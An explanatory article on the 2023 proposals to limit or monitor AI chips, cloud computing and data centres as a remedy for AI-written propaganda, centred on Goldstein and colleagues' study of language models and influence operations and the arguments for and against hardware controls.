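# Restricting AI hardware to fight misinformation: the 2023 proposals and the arguments for and against them

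## How AI models run and how influence operations work

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the hardware it needs. In 2023 several researchers, companies and campaign groups proposed that governments limit or monitor this hardware, and some named propaganda and misinformation among the harms they hoped to reduce. Critics answered that governments could not enforce such limits and that the limits would protect the leading companies. Following the dispute requires some knowledge of engineering, chiefly the difference between building a model and using one, and some terms from the study of propaganda.

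### Training a model and running it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, a model may split "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able" (US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, 2026). To make each prediction, the model passes the preceding text through a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units. Every connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight.

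For practical purposes, a finished model is a very large file of weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (the weights and a few other learned values). Anyone with a copy of the file and a suitable machine can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

Training sets the model's weights. The network predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each round of errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, the most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but matching an older one is much cheaper. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train in 2020; two years later the company MosaicML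 matched its performance for under $500,000, as Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) noted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a joint study by researchers at OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown.

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on a small, specialised set of texts. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs a fraction of what the original training did. Goldstein and colleagues describe a researcher who fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on posts from the message board 4chan, then put more than 30,000 of its outputs on the board.

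Running a model, or inference, is the computation that produces each answer, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a single copy of even a very capable model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Developers can often compress a large model so that it runs on less powerful machines. How much hardware a propaganda campaign would need depends on the size of the model and the volume of text. Across the whole economy, running models takes more computing power than training them because so many people use them. Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90 per cent of its AI workload. A company that serves millions of users therefore needs far more chips than one person running a single copy.

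Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. An ordinary computer's main processor handles a few instructions at a time, while a GPU performs a great many calculations at once, which suited it first to drawing images and later to neural networks. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), which sets out the company's proposals for regulation, describes the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI developed its GPT models as having more than 10,000 GPUs and network connections that carry 400 gigabits per second to each server. Chips that train a model together need fast connections because they must keep exchanging results. Gaming consoles and gaming laptops use less advanced GPUs. Policy writers usually reserve "AI chip" for the data-centre kind, and they use "compute" for both the hardware and the number of operations it performs.

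### Three ways to use a model, and who can watch

Most people use a model that runs on its provider's servers. Their app or website sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the provider runs the model and returns the answer. The customer does not hold the weights, so the provider can choose who uses the model and cut them off. It can also inspect prompts and answers and link them to an account. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and they can monitor that too.

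A provider can see a request but may not know its purpose. A marketing firm that orders fifty short posts about a candidate might want them for an open campaign or for fifty fake voters. Goldstein and colleagues expected such firms to get access because they also have legitimate business. The state can't see the requests directly, so it learns only what the provider reports or can be compelled to hand over.

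A second option is to download a model and run it on rented chips. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and a customer can load them onto machines in the cloud, meaning someone else's data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China. The model's developer sees nothing of this use. The cloud company knows which account is paying and how many hours of chip time it uses. It can often distinguish training from running, because a model that serves the public produces constant internet traffic, whereas a training run mostly reads data stored nearby. The text itself is much harder to see. Sastry and colleagues explain that a chip receives only very low-level instructions, and that crude monitoring of customers' work could expose private and commercial secrets. A government could learn more about the customers through a know-your-customer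 rule like the ones banks follow, which would require the cloud company to verify who is buying.

Outsiders can see hardly anything of how a model is used on a private computer. The user downloads an open-weight model, can then disconnect from the internet, and generates text without sending a prompt to anybody. A download site may record the transfer, and a shop may record the sale of the graphics card, but neither record shows what the model later wrote. Many open models are available. USCC lists DeepSeek V4 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss among them, and by the end of 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Some open models are small enough to need far less computing power than the leading systems, though they are less capable.

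A model can move between these cases without anyone shipping a chip. Microsoft observed that moving weights across borders is "currently trivial", and a thief who copies a closed model's weights can run it without the developer seeing how it is used. Whatever its source, the text still has to reach readers, usually through a social network, where platform staff can see the accounts that post it and outside researchers can see at least some of the pattern.

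### Misinformation, disinformation, propaganda and influence operations

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false, though definitions vary. The 150 academic specialists questioned for *A survey of expert views on misinformation* defined it as false and misleading information but disagreed about how much intention matters. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* uses the term only for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm. The broader definition has the advantage that nobody has to guess what the person sharing the content believed.

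Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. A person who invents a story about a poisoned reservoir spreads disinformation, while a neighbour who believes it and passes it on spreads misinformation. The Council of Europe also uses the term "mal-information" for genuine information shared to cause harm, such as private messages leaked to ruin an opponent.

Propaganda is distinguished more by its purpose than by whether it is true. Goldstein and colleagues define it as "information designed to shape perceptions to further an actor's interest", which includes a recruitment poster that openly names the ministry behind it. An influence operation, by contrast, is a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience, regardless of who runs it or whether its messages are true.

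An influence operation can mislead people even if every statement it posts is true. Suppose a government wants people in a neighbouring country to oppose a new dam. Its employees open two hundred accounts under invented local names and use them to post accurate newspaper reports about the dam's rising cost. A fact-checker would find no errors in the reports, but readers would still be misled, because they would think that two hundred local people are angry about the dam.

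Some influence operations try to persuade people, and others try to rouse those who already agree. Others post so much that an awkward story gets lost, in which case the quality of any single message hardly matters. Some operators are domestic. In 2020 Facebook suspended fake accounts that it linked to staff of the Brazilian president, Jair Bolsonaro, and two of his sons, among others. Between 2016 and early 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Twitter removed well over a hundred operations from dozens of countries, counting only those that somebody found and made public.

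### Actors, behaviour and content

Researchers often divide an influence operation into actors, behaviour and content, the "ABC" framework that Camille François set out in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). The actors are the people behind the campaign, who typically hide their identities. Behaviour covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts, paid clicks and offices of employees posting under false names. Content is what the posts contain, and it is the only part that an ordinary user can easily judge.

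François illustrated the scheme with a hoax of 11 September 2014. Twitter accounts reported a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. Videos of the supposed accident appeared online, and someone sent officials and journalists the message "Take shelter!" Officials soon established that there had been no accident, so the content was false. Investigators later found that the accounts had acted together to imitate a spontaneous local panic. It took a few more years to identify the actor as the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in Saint Petersburg whose staff ran fake accounts.

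The three parts do not always occur together, which is why the distinction is useful in practice. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines, saying it had acted "based on their behavior, not the content they posted". The operators had coordinated with one another and used fake accounts. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs among the posts, but Facebook had not needed them to justify the removal. In other cases, genuine activists use automated accounts disguised as people to promote a cause they believe in.

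François also noticed that public debate in the United States had concentrated on actors, technology companies on behaviour, and governments on content, perhaps because content is the easiest to see. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* later proposed distribution as a fourth element, and the Carnegie Endowment (2020) added degree (the scale of an operation) and effect (what it achieves).

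### Where a government could control hardware

The appeal of hardware to regulators is that it is physical. Once a model's weights or the design of an algorithm are public, copies spread at almost no cost, but an inspector can count chips and a seller can refuse to deliver them. Chips also pass through few hands on the way to a data centre. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put the share of one American designer, Nvidia, at more than 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs. Controls on manufacture and sale affect chips that have yet to reach a buyer, while rules for data centres and cloud companies can reach chips already at work. There are seven main places where a government could step in:

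- Chip-making machines: the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, so a government with authority over its sales could decide which factories get them.
- Chip factories: TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips under contract for Nvidia and many others, and a government could require such a factory to refuse certain orders or to register every advanced chip it produces.
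- Chip sales and exports: a government could demand a licence before a chip leaves the country, or oblige sellers and resellers to enter each transfer in a registry.
- Data centres: the largest AI sites use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes, which makes them hard to hide and gives a government the chance to license their operators or require reports from them.
- Cloud rental: companies that rent out chips could have to verify their customers' identities, report unusually large jobs and turn some customers away.
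- The chip itself: designers could build in an identifying mark, a secure log of the chip's work, a limit on how many other chips it can connect to, or a means of disabling it remotely.
- Consumer devices: a government could in principle extend any of these measures to laptops, phones and gaming cards, although Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

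## The January 2023 report that listed hardware controls against propaganda

The idea of restricting AI hardware to limit propaganda reached a wide public in early 2023 through a study by Goldstein and colleagues, who did not recommend it. They examined how language models might change influence operations and the possible responses. Hardware control was one of 14 measures they considered, and they discussed it in little more than a page.

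### Origins of the study

The report came out of more than a year of work by OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory, which investigated the abuse of social networks, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. In October 2021 they brought together 30 specialists in disinformation and machine learning for a two-day workshop. They sent the group a white paper, did several more months of research and took comments on a draft. The six authors warned that the report did not represent a consensus of the participants.

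The workshop met a year before ChatGPT was released. By the time the study came out, on 11 January 2023, the chatbot was famous, and reporters read the study as a warning about it. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023) called the warning "particularly eye-catching" because it came from OpenAI. Two of the six authors were OpenAI policy researchers, though one had since left the company. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that their backgrounds might bias them, since several worked directly for AI developers. Those ties are relevant to the charge that hardware controls benefit established companies.

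On the day the study was published, CyberScoop reported that nobody had yet caught an influence operation using a large language model. The study was therefore a forecast, a task its authors called "inherently speculative". They limited it to text, partly because other researchers had paid more attention to faked images and video, and partly because machine-written text seemed especially hard to recognise. They were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but said much less about how large the effect would be. Josh Goldstein, the lead author, told CyberScoop that it was critical to avoid "threat inflation".

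### Four stages and fourteen measures

Goldstein and colleagues organised their countermeasures around a "kill chain", the series of steps an attacker must complete, any of which a defender can try to interrupt. A propagandist who wants to use a language model needs four things. Somebody must have built a model that writes realistic text. The propagandist must have reliable access to such a model, by using someone else's, building one or stealing one. There must be a way to distribute the text, such as a network of fake accounts. Finally, the text must reach people it can influence.

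The table lists the measures by stage, with the main drawback Goldstein and colleagues noted for each. "Radioactive" data, in the third row, is material altered slightly so that it leaves a detectable trace in the output of any model trained on it.

| Stage | Measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Developers build models with more detectable output | Technically hard, and developers would have to coordinate |
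| Building the model | Developers build models that keep closer to the facts | Methods are immature and would affect only some operations |
| Building the model | Developers spread "radioactive" data online | May not work, and may be easy to circumvent |
| Building the model | Governments restrict the collection of training data | Needs strong political will |
| Building the model | Governments control access to AI hardware | Could raise geopolitical tension and hurt legitimate businesses |
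| Access to the model | AI providers restrict how customers use models | Providers would have to coordinate, and legitimate uses could suffer |
| Access to the model | AI providers develop new norms for releasing models | Could concentrate capabilities in a few companies |
| Access to the model | AI providers close security holes | Blocks only one route to a model |
| Distributing the text | Platforms and AI providers identify AI text together | Misses platforms that stay out, and perhaps encrypted channels |
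| Distributing the text | Platforms require proof that a person is posting | Determined operators can often get past current tests |
| Distributing the text | Bodies that take public comments reduce their exposure to AI text | Could discourage the public from commenting |
| Distributing the text | Industry adopts standards for recording where content came from | Needs coordination on a large scale |
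| Forming beliefs | Institutions run media literacy campaigns | May reduce trust in legitimate content |
| Forming beliefs | Developers offer AI tools that help people judge information | Tools may be biased, and users may lean on them too much |

Only two of the 14 measures are for governments to impose, and both apply when developers are building models. All 14 deal specifically with language models. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that influence operations can succeed without AI, so they presented the list as an addition to existing work against them.

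The report assesses each measure by four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether engineers could implement it, leaving politics aside. Social feasibility is whether it could work politically, legally and institutionally, which depends on whether one actor could carry it out alone, whether the people responsible have a reason to do so, and whether existing law allows it. Downside risk is the harm the measure might cause, such as censorship or bias against certain languages. Impact is how far it would reduce the threat from AI-enabled influence operations.

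Measures that do well on one criterion often do badly on another. For example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would have an enormous impact, but nobody could do it. Warning people about such text is easy and would achieve little. Goldstein and colleagues assessed the measures in short descriptions, without scores, and deliberately did not say which were worth trying and which to ignore. They concluded that no reasonable set of measures would fully prevent propagandists from using the technology, though a combination might make an important difference.

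### The section on hardware

Goldstein and colleagues observed that the most reliable way to keep large language models out of influence operations is not to build them. They thought a complete halt to development extremely unlikely and considered lesser interventions. Hardware control comes closer to a halt than most of these because it would prevent some future models from being built.

The section covers five kinds of control. A government could cap the computing power that any one organisation may use to train AI. It could restrict exports of specialised chips and the machines that make them, as the United States did to China in October 2022. It could also require any project large enough to produce a sophisticated language model to get approval from its cloud company, or cloud companies could adopt such a rule voluntarily.

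The other two controls would give the government information without blocking anything. One would require developers to disclose any AI project that used more than a set amount of computing power. Under the other, officials could keep "stock and flow" accounts of high-end chips, recording how many each owner holds and each transfer between owners. These accounts would help identify who is capable of training a large model, but would not show what anyone had done with the chips.

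Goldstein and colleagues wrote that monitoring might be difficult because even a huge training run would use a tiny part of the world's computing capacity. They cited an estimate that developers could train a model 200 times larger than the largest then existing with less than 0.5 per cent of worldwide cloud computing. They attributed this to *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), and the figure seems to rest on the largest case considered there, a model with 100 trillion parameters. That is about 190 times the size of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model announced in October 2021. Lohn and Musser calculated that training the larger model would occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion. They estimated that about 35 million AI processors went into data centres annually, so the run would take roughly 0.2 per cent of a year's supply.

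The 35 million is a rough estimate. Lohn and Musser started from Nvidia's total shipments of about 75 million GPUs a year. Data centres brought in 37 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so they assumed that data centres also received 37 per cent of its chips, or 28 million. They then scaled this up to cover the whole market, of which Nvidia had about 80 per cent. But they thought the true total was probably lower, because a data-centre chip costs far more than a gaming chip and the same revenue therefore represents fewer chips. If the total were a tenth as large, the hypothetical training run would use more than 2 per cent of it.

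Even the smaller percentage is weak evidence that a regulator would miss such a project. A customer who uses 83,000 chips for a year and spends $2 billion is conspicuous to the supplier, however many chips exist elsewhere. By comparison, Megatron-Turing NLG used 4,480 chips. Computing power has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. That share covers research, training and answering users' requests, so it isn't directly comparable to the figure for one training run, but it suggests that the biggest developers now stand out from other users of AI chips.

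Goldstein and colleagues noted that regulators had little way to tell whether a large buyer of computing power planned to train a language model or run climate simulations. They expected this to become easier if AI chips grew more distinct from other chips. For example, AI training can tolerate less precise arithmetic than much scientific work can, and manufacturers were designing chips to take advantage of this.

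According to the report, export controls and limits on cloud access would be easier to implement than monitoring, and extending the American controls to more countries seemed feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. Enforcement would have to deal with buyers who had stockpiled chips and traders who resold them through third countries. Controls could also give other states a reason to develop their own chip industries, although some analysts doubted that China could produce enough of its own chip-making equipment.

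Goldstein and colleagues had two larger reservations. They called export controls on hardware "a blunt instrument", with far-reaching effects on world trade and on many industries unrelated to AI. They also noted that the most impactful propagandists are often governments, which could plausibly get round the restrictions. If they are right, the controls would most restrict small operators with little money, who on average do less damage.

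Hardware control did fairly well on the two feasibility criteria. Some versions would need no new technology, and a government could limit chips or cloud computing by itself. Most other measures for the model-building stage would need agreement among every developer able to build a large model. On downside risk, Goldstein and colleagues repeated their warning that hardware control could harm international relations and legitimate business.

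The entry for impact is the weakest. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that American export controls would largely affect the development of future language models in other jurisdictions. But they had defined impact as the reduction in the threat from influence operations, and the entry gives no estimate of that reduction, even a qualitative one. A foreign laboratory might train fewer models while propagandists in the same country kept using models from elsewhere. Export controls would also do nothing about operators inside the United States, and Goldstein and colleagues reported that many commentators consider domestic influence operations the most worrying kind.

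### Building models and running them

All five controls concern building models. Caps, disclosure duties and cloud approvals would apply to the large blocks of computing power that training requires. Export controls can also reduce the number of chips available for running models, but Goldstein and colleagues discussed only their effect on a country's ability to produce new models. They did not ask how much hardware a propagandist would need to run a finished model, or whether a government could restrict that hardware.

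This leaves a large gap, because the propagandists they described didn't need to train a model from scratch. They could fine-tune public models, pay for access to commercial ones or steal weights. The six also noted that stricter norms for releasing models were unlikely to keep propagandists from models that were already public. The same is true of a limit on training. Micah Musser, one of the six, compared the costs of the options later in 2023. His *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, published by CSET, found that cheaply fine-tuning a decent model would almost always make more economic sense than training a large one from scratch.

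Limits on future models might also make little difference because existing ones may be good enough for propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues judged in 2023 that machines were already close to writing convincing tweet-length posts. If most operations work by flooding a network with short messages, a more capable model adds little, and propagandists may not want one.

The best reply is that nobody knew what later models would be able to do. Goldstein and colleagues worried about abilities that might appear as a side effect of making models larger, such as persuading someone over a long conversation. Older models would not give propagandists such an ability, so a limit on training might keep it out of their reach for a while. The limit would work equally well whether or not the developer intended the model for propaganda.

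The study connects hardware with running models only once, in a different section, 5.3.1, on the restrictions that AI providers could place on their customers. After discussing access through an API, Goldstein and colleagues mentioned research on models that work only on specialised hardware. They thought this might help to control who uses a model and to trace text back to its source. If the restriction worked, copied weights would be useless on an ordinary graphics card. They gave the idea one sentence and recommended more research. Developers would have to build in the restriction before releasing a model, so it could not affect ordinary models that people had already downloaded.

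### How the press reported the study

In February 2023 Vice brought the study to a new audience with an article titled *OpenAI Proposes Government Restrict AI Chips to Prevent Propaganda Explosion*. Almost every part of that headline is inaccurate. Six people from three institutions wrote the study, and four of them did not work for OpenAI. They listed chip restrictions as one of 14 possibilities and declined to endorse any of them. The word "explosion" fits poorly with their caution about exaggerating the threat.

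The Vice article was better than its headline. The reporter described all four stages and mentioned hardware alongside detection, media literacy and limits on data collection. The reporter also quoted the "blunt instrument" passage and noted that OpenAI did not explicitly endorse the measures. However, the longest quotation about hardware was the researchers' statement that extending American export controls to other countries "seems feasible". They were assessing whether governments could do it, but the statement reads like advocacy under a headline with the word "proposes".

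OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the study, "we do not explicitly endorse or rate mitigations". It explained that a measure might reduce the threat and still be a bad idea, because it could cause other harm or prove unworkable. When Vice asked for comment, OpenAI referred the reporter to that announcement.

LS:N Global's *Researchers ask US government for OpenAI legislation* told subscribers that the researchers had "called on the US government" to act, and included restrictions on hardware exports among the demands. The study contains no such appeal, though it takes most of its examples from the United States, which may explain the mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT* was more careful, reporting that the researchers gave policymakers four guiding questions and did not evaluate the individual measures.

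Specialists responded more calmly. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a comment the week after the study appeared. Three of the comment's writers had attended the 2021 workshop. The writers praised the study as "deep and well-balanced" and listed limits on computing hardware among the strategies it explored, without supporting or opposing them. They wanted more attention to how AI could help, for example by making misleading content easier to detect and so more expensive to spread.

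### The argument in five premises

Goldstein and colleagues were surveying options, so they had no need to build a case for hardware controls. Someone who does want to argue for them as a remedy for propaganda needs five premises:

1. Language models make influence operations cheaper or better.
2. Cheaper or better operations change what people believe.
3. Propagandists depend on scarce hardware, either directly or through the models they use.
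4. Governments can limit access to that hardware.
5. The gain outweighs the cost to trade, competition and freedom.

The case fails if any one of these is false, so each deserves to be put as strongly as it can be.

Supporters of hardware controls can argue that language models offer propagandists more than savings on wages. Goldstein and colleagues expected models to write fluently for audiences whose language and culture the propagandist barely knows. Investigators often expose a campaign because its accounts repeat the same sentences, but a model can word every post differently. It might also hold thousands of private conversations at once, which no office of paid writers could afford.

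The premise about belief is stronger if it includes making people doubt honest sources as well as converting them to a new opinion. Goldstein and colleagues gave an example of apparent persuasion. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the American government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27 per cent of African Americans still believed it. The example shows how long such a belief can last, but not how much of it the Soviet campaign caused, since people may have had other reasons to distrust their government. More recent campaigns are also hard to judge, because researchers usually have to rely on clicks and shares. In his interview with CyberScoop, Goldstein warned against assuming that operations have a major impact "just because they exist".

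Propagandists most plausibly depend on AI hardware indirectly. A small propaganda firm may never buy a data-centre chip, but it downloads a model that some company needed thousands of them to build. A government that limited that company's chips could affect the firm without finding it. But the limit would equally affect every other user of the model, including hospitals, schools and the researchers who track propaganda.

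Supporters' best evidence that governments could restrict AI hardware is the concentrated supply chain for chips and cloud computing. Officials would need cooperation from a few companies and the countries where they operate, but they would not have to watch millions of users.

The premise that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks is the hardest to defend on propaganda alone. A supporter can strengthen it by noting that governments may restrict chips for other reasons, such as military competition. If they have already accepted the drawbacks, any reduction in propaganda is an extra benefit without added drawbacks. This would justify counting reduced propaganda among the benefits of an existing policy, but it gives no reason to make the policy stricter. Goldstein and colleagues did not try to quantify the benefits or the drawbacks.

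### Preventing operations, making them dearer and delaying them

How strong the premises need to be depends on what the controls are meant to do. Participants in the 2023 debate often didn't distinguish between three aims: preventing AI-enabled operations, making them more expensive, and delaying them.

Prevention is the hardest goal to meet, because a government would have to keep every adequate model from every determined propagandist, including models that anyone can download and models that another state trains for itself. Goldstein and colleagues ruled out achieving this even with all 14 measures combined, so hardware controls can hardly achieve it alone. A propagandist who lost access could also go back to human writers.

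Raising the price is a more modest goal, and a partial control could achieve it. Goldstein and colleagues noted that restricting access to the best private models can impose real costs even when good public models exist. Whether a hardware control does the same depends on who pays. If a limit on chips doubled the cost of training a new model, a state that trains its own propaganda model would pay the full increase. A firm that subscribes to a commercial chatbot might pay somewhat more if the provider raised its prices, and someone running an old model on their own machine would pay nothing extra.

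Delay is the aim closest to what Goldstein and colleagues wrote about hardware, since they expected the American controls to slow the growth of computing power in China. The length of a delay depends partly on how fast developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. By one measure cited in the report, the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. If language models improved at that rate, a developer limited to a quarter of the computing power a model needed would have to wait for two halvings, or 32 months. With a tenth, the wait would be about 53 months. Faster progress or smuggled chips would shorten both waits.

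Such a delay would apply only to unreleased models, and its value would depend on what others did in the meantime. Many companies would need to agree on standards for recording where content came from, and platforms would need time to arrange with AI providers how to identify machine-written text. If they made no progress on either, a model that arrived two or four years later would still face the same defences.

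## Other hardware proposals of 2023 and the harms they named

Between March and October 2023, other researchers, companies, campaigners and politicians asked governments to adopt hardware controls, which Goldstein and colleagues had only surveyed. Most mentioned misinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), but they seldom gave either as the reason for the hardware rule. They were usually more worried about what more powerful future systems might do.

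A hard case makes the proposals easier to compare. Suppose five people want to sway a local election. They download an open-weight model, run it offline on two gaming computers from an ordinary shop, and then post its output from a few dozen fake accounts. Because they have not trained a model, rented computing power or bought unusual hardware, a hardware rule could do little to stop them, though it could still be useful against others.

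### Permission for large training runs

The first proposal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

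The letter contains four questions about what society should allow, and the first is "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The other three concern lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. The institutions and rules that the signatories wanted included a hardware measure, the tracking of "large pools of computational capability", but they did not explain how this would reduce propaganda. Like any limit on training, a pause would have left existing models in use and at best given people time to prepare other defences. One defence the signatories wanted was watermarking, which puts a hidden mark in machine-made content so that others can recognise it.

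Three weeks later the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which gives governments detailed advice. The paper begins with misinformation, warning that AI can already produce "authentic-looking fakes" that erode a society's shared facts and inflame political tensions. It then covers discrimination, unemployment, concentrated corporate power, weapons, and AI systems that might pursue their own goals at humanity's expense.

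The second of its seven recommendations concerns computing power. The institute argued that the amount of computation used to train a system largely corresponds to its capabilities and potential for harm. It cited an estimate that training GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as the next largest model and about seventy times as much as GPT-3. It also made the familiar points that computing power is easy to measure and comes from few suppliers.

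Under the institute's plan, a developer that wanted a large amount of specialised computing power would first have to complete a risk assessment. The assessment would include a plan for reducing harm to individuals and society, and would cover harm that might arise when other companies built products on the model. Governments would monitor chip use in data centres in their territory. The chips would carry firmware (built-in low-level software) that could alert a regulator to a large unauthorised training run.

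The institute also wanted cloud companies and high-volume sellers of computing components to check their customers' identities. American export licences applied only to certain destinations, so they did not help officials notice a large stock of chips building up inside the United States. Chinese companies had also got round the licences by renting chips from cloud providers.

Nearly all of this concerns training. The exception is a requirement that AI laboratories check their customers, which could affect people who only run a model. A propagandist with a commercial account might then have to give a real name. But that check would need no control on chips, because the laboratory would make it when selling access to its model.

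### Checks on cloud customers

The most detailed plan for customer checks came in October from Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that American cloud companies verify any customer who uses as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4. Egan and Heim put the cost of training GPT-4 at an estimated $50 million, so the rule would have applied to only a handful of models at the time.

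Cloud companies could measure computing use from their billing records. They charge by the chip-hour, so a customer who rents 1,000 chips for 100 hours pays for 100,000 chip-hours. Multiplying that by the number of operations each chip performs in an hour gives a total to compare with the threshold. The company would not need to look at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Before the customer crossed it, the company would have to establish who owned and ran the customer's business and broadly what the computing was for. A customer who reached the threshold without passing these checks would lose access.

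The cloud company would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, for example those with unclear sources of money or strong ties to a country of concern. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme and could order a company to cut off a customer who broke the rules. Egan and Heim thought this more precise than an export ban, because a cloud company can end a rental at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip once it has left the country.

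Egan and Heim took the idea from banking and acknowledged its problems there. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their payments into smaller ones in response. An AI developer might likewise divide a project among several accounts or cloud companies. To catch this, the cloud companies would have to share information about customers, which competition law might restrict. Egan and Heim still expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than the threshold or far more.

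Egan and Heim mention misinformation and electoral interference once in their summary, and later list persuasive deepfakes among the things future models might produce. Their main reasons are China's military use of American chips, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Their proposal doesn't cover running models, though they think governments might want to oversee this in future. They acknowledge that the scheme would miss smaller models that already help people do harm. They argue that a threshold low enough to include every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

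Egan and Heim also report a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the AI company Inflection. According to their summary of a Financial Times article, he wanted the United States to limit use of its most advanced chips to those who accepted minimum standards. The condition could cover running AI models as well as training them, since buyers use the same chips for both. Egan and Heim say the proposal was meant to spread AI standards internationally and do not connect it with misinformation.

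### Licences for models and data centres

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law on 16 May 2023. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could withdraw a licence to enforce safety standards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). The licence would apply to the AI system, so hardware would matter only if the agency used it to find out who was building such a system.

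Disinformation was a theme of that hearing from its first minute. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat in the chair, opened with a recording of an AI imitation of his voice reading words written by ChatGPT. It listed "the proliferation of disinformation" among the results of technology outpacing regulation (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal recalled the demonstration at a later hearing, on 12 September (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025, *Oversight of A.I*). It was a good illustration of how easily someone could fake a politician's speech, but the software was already on the market, and a licence for more powerful systems would not necessarily have covered it.

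Microsoft endorsed Altman's idea nine days after his testimony and extended it to data centres. Under its plan for critical infrastructure, a company could use AI to control an electricity grid, a water system or city traffic only from a licensed data centre. Engineers would build a "safety brake" into the AI system, and the data centre's operator would need a separate way to intervene if that brake failed. The plan addresses the danger of an AI system going wrong while controlling something physical, not the spread of propaganda.

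A separate part of the blueprint deals with "highly capable" models, whatever their use. A developer would have to notify a regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous abilities and let outside experts test it. The developer could then release it only for permitted uses and in a licensed data centre. The centre's operator would have to meet physical security and cybersecurity standards, and might have to report any computing job that looked like a large training run. Of all the 2023 proposals, this one has the most comprehensive rules for running models.

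Microsoft suggested initially defining "highly capable" by the amount of computation used in training. It expected that measure to become less reliable as training grew more efficient, and wanted regulators to move soon to a definition based on what a model can do.

In September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a short outline for a law. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit companies seeking a licence. The outline mentions hardware only in a passage on national security, which calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and AI hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. A year later, AGORA's policy database entry for the outline,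 *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), still classed it as a proposal.

### Chips that need a regular green light

In June 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about catastrophic risks from AI, suggested a way to make chips enforce the rules. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* builds on Nvidia's use of driver licences to steer data-centre customers towards its more expensive products. A driver is the software a computer uses to control a graphics card. Under the scheme, data-centre GPUs would work only with drivers that carried a valid cryptographic signature. Each chip would also need a periodic "green light" from a regulator and would disable itself without one.

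To keep receiving the signal, an owner would have to show a complete record of who had held the chip since it was made. The owner would also have to admit inspectors, who could arrive at random to check that the chips were being used as declared. Because the signal controls the whole chip, withholding it would stop the chip from both training and running AI models. But the scheme mainly targets large training runs, and developers would have to declare each run's size, its data and the model's expected abilities.

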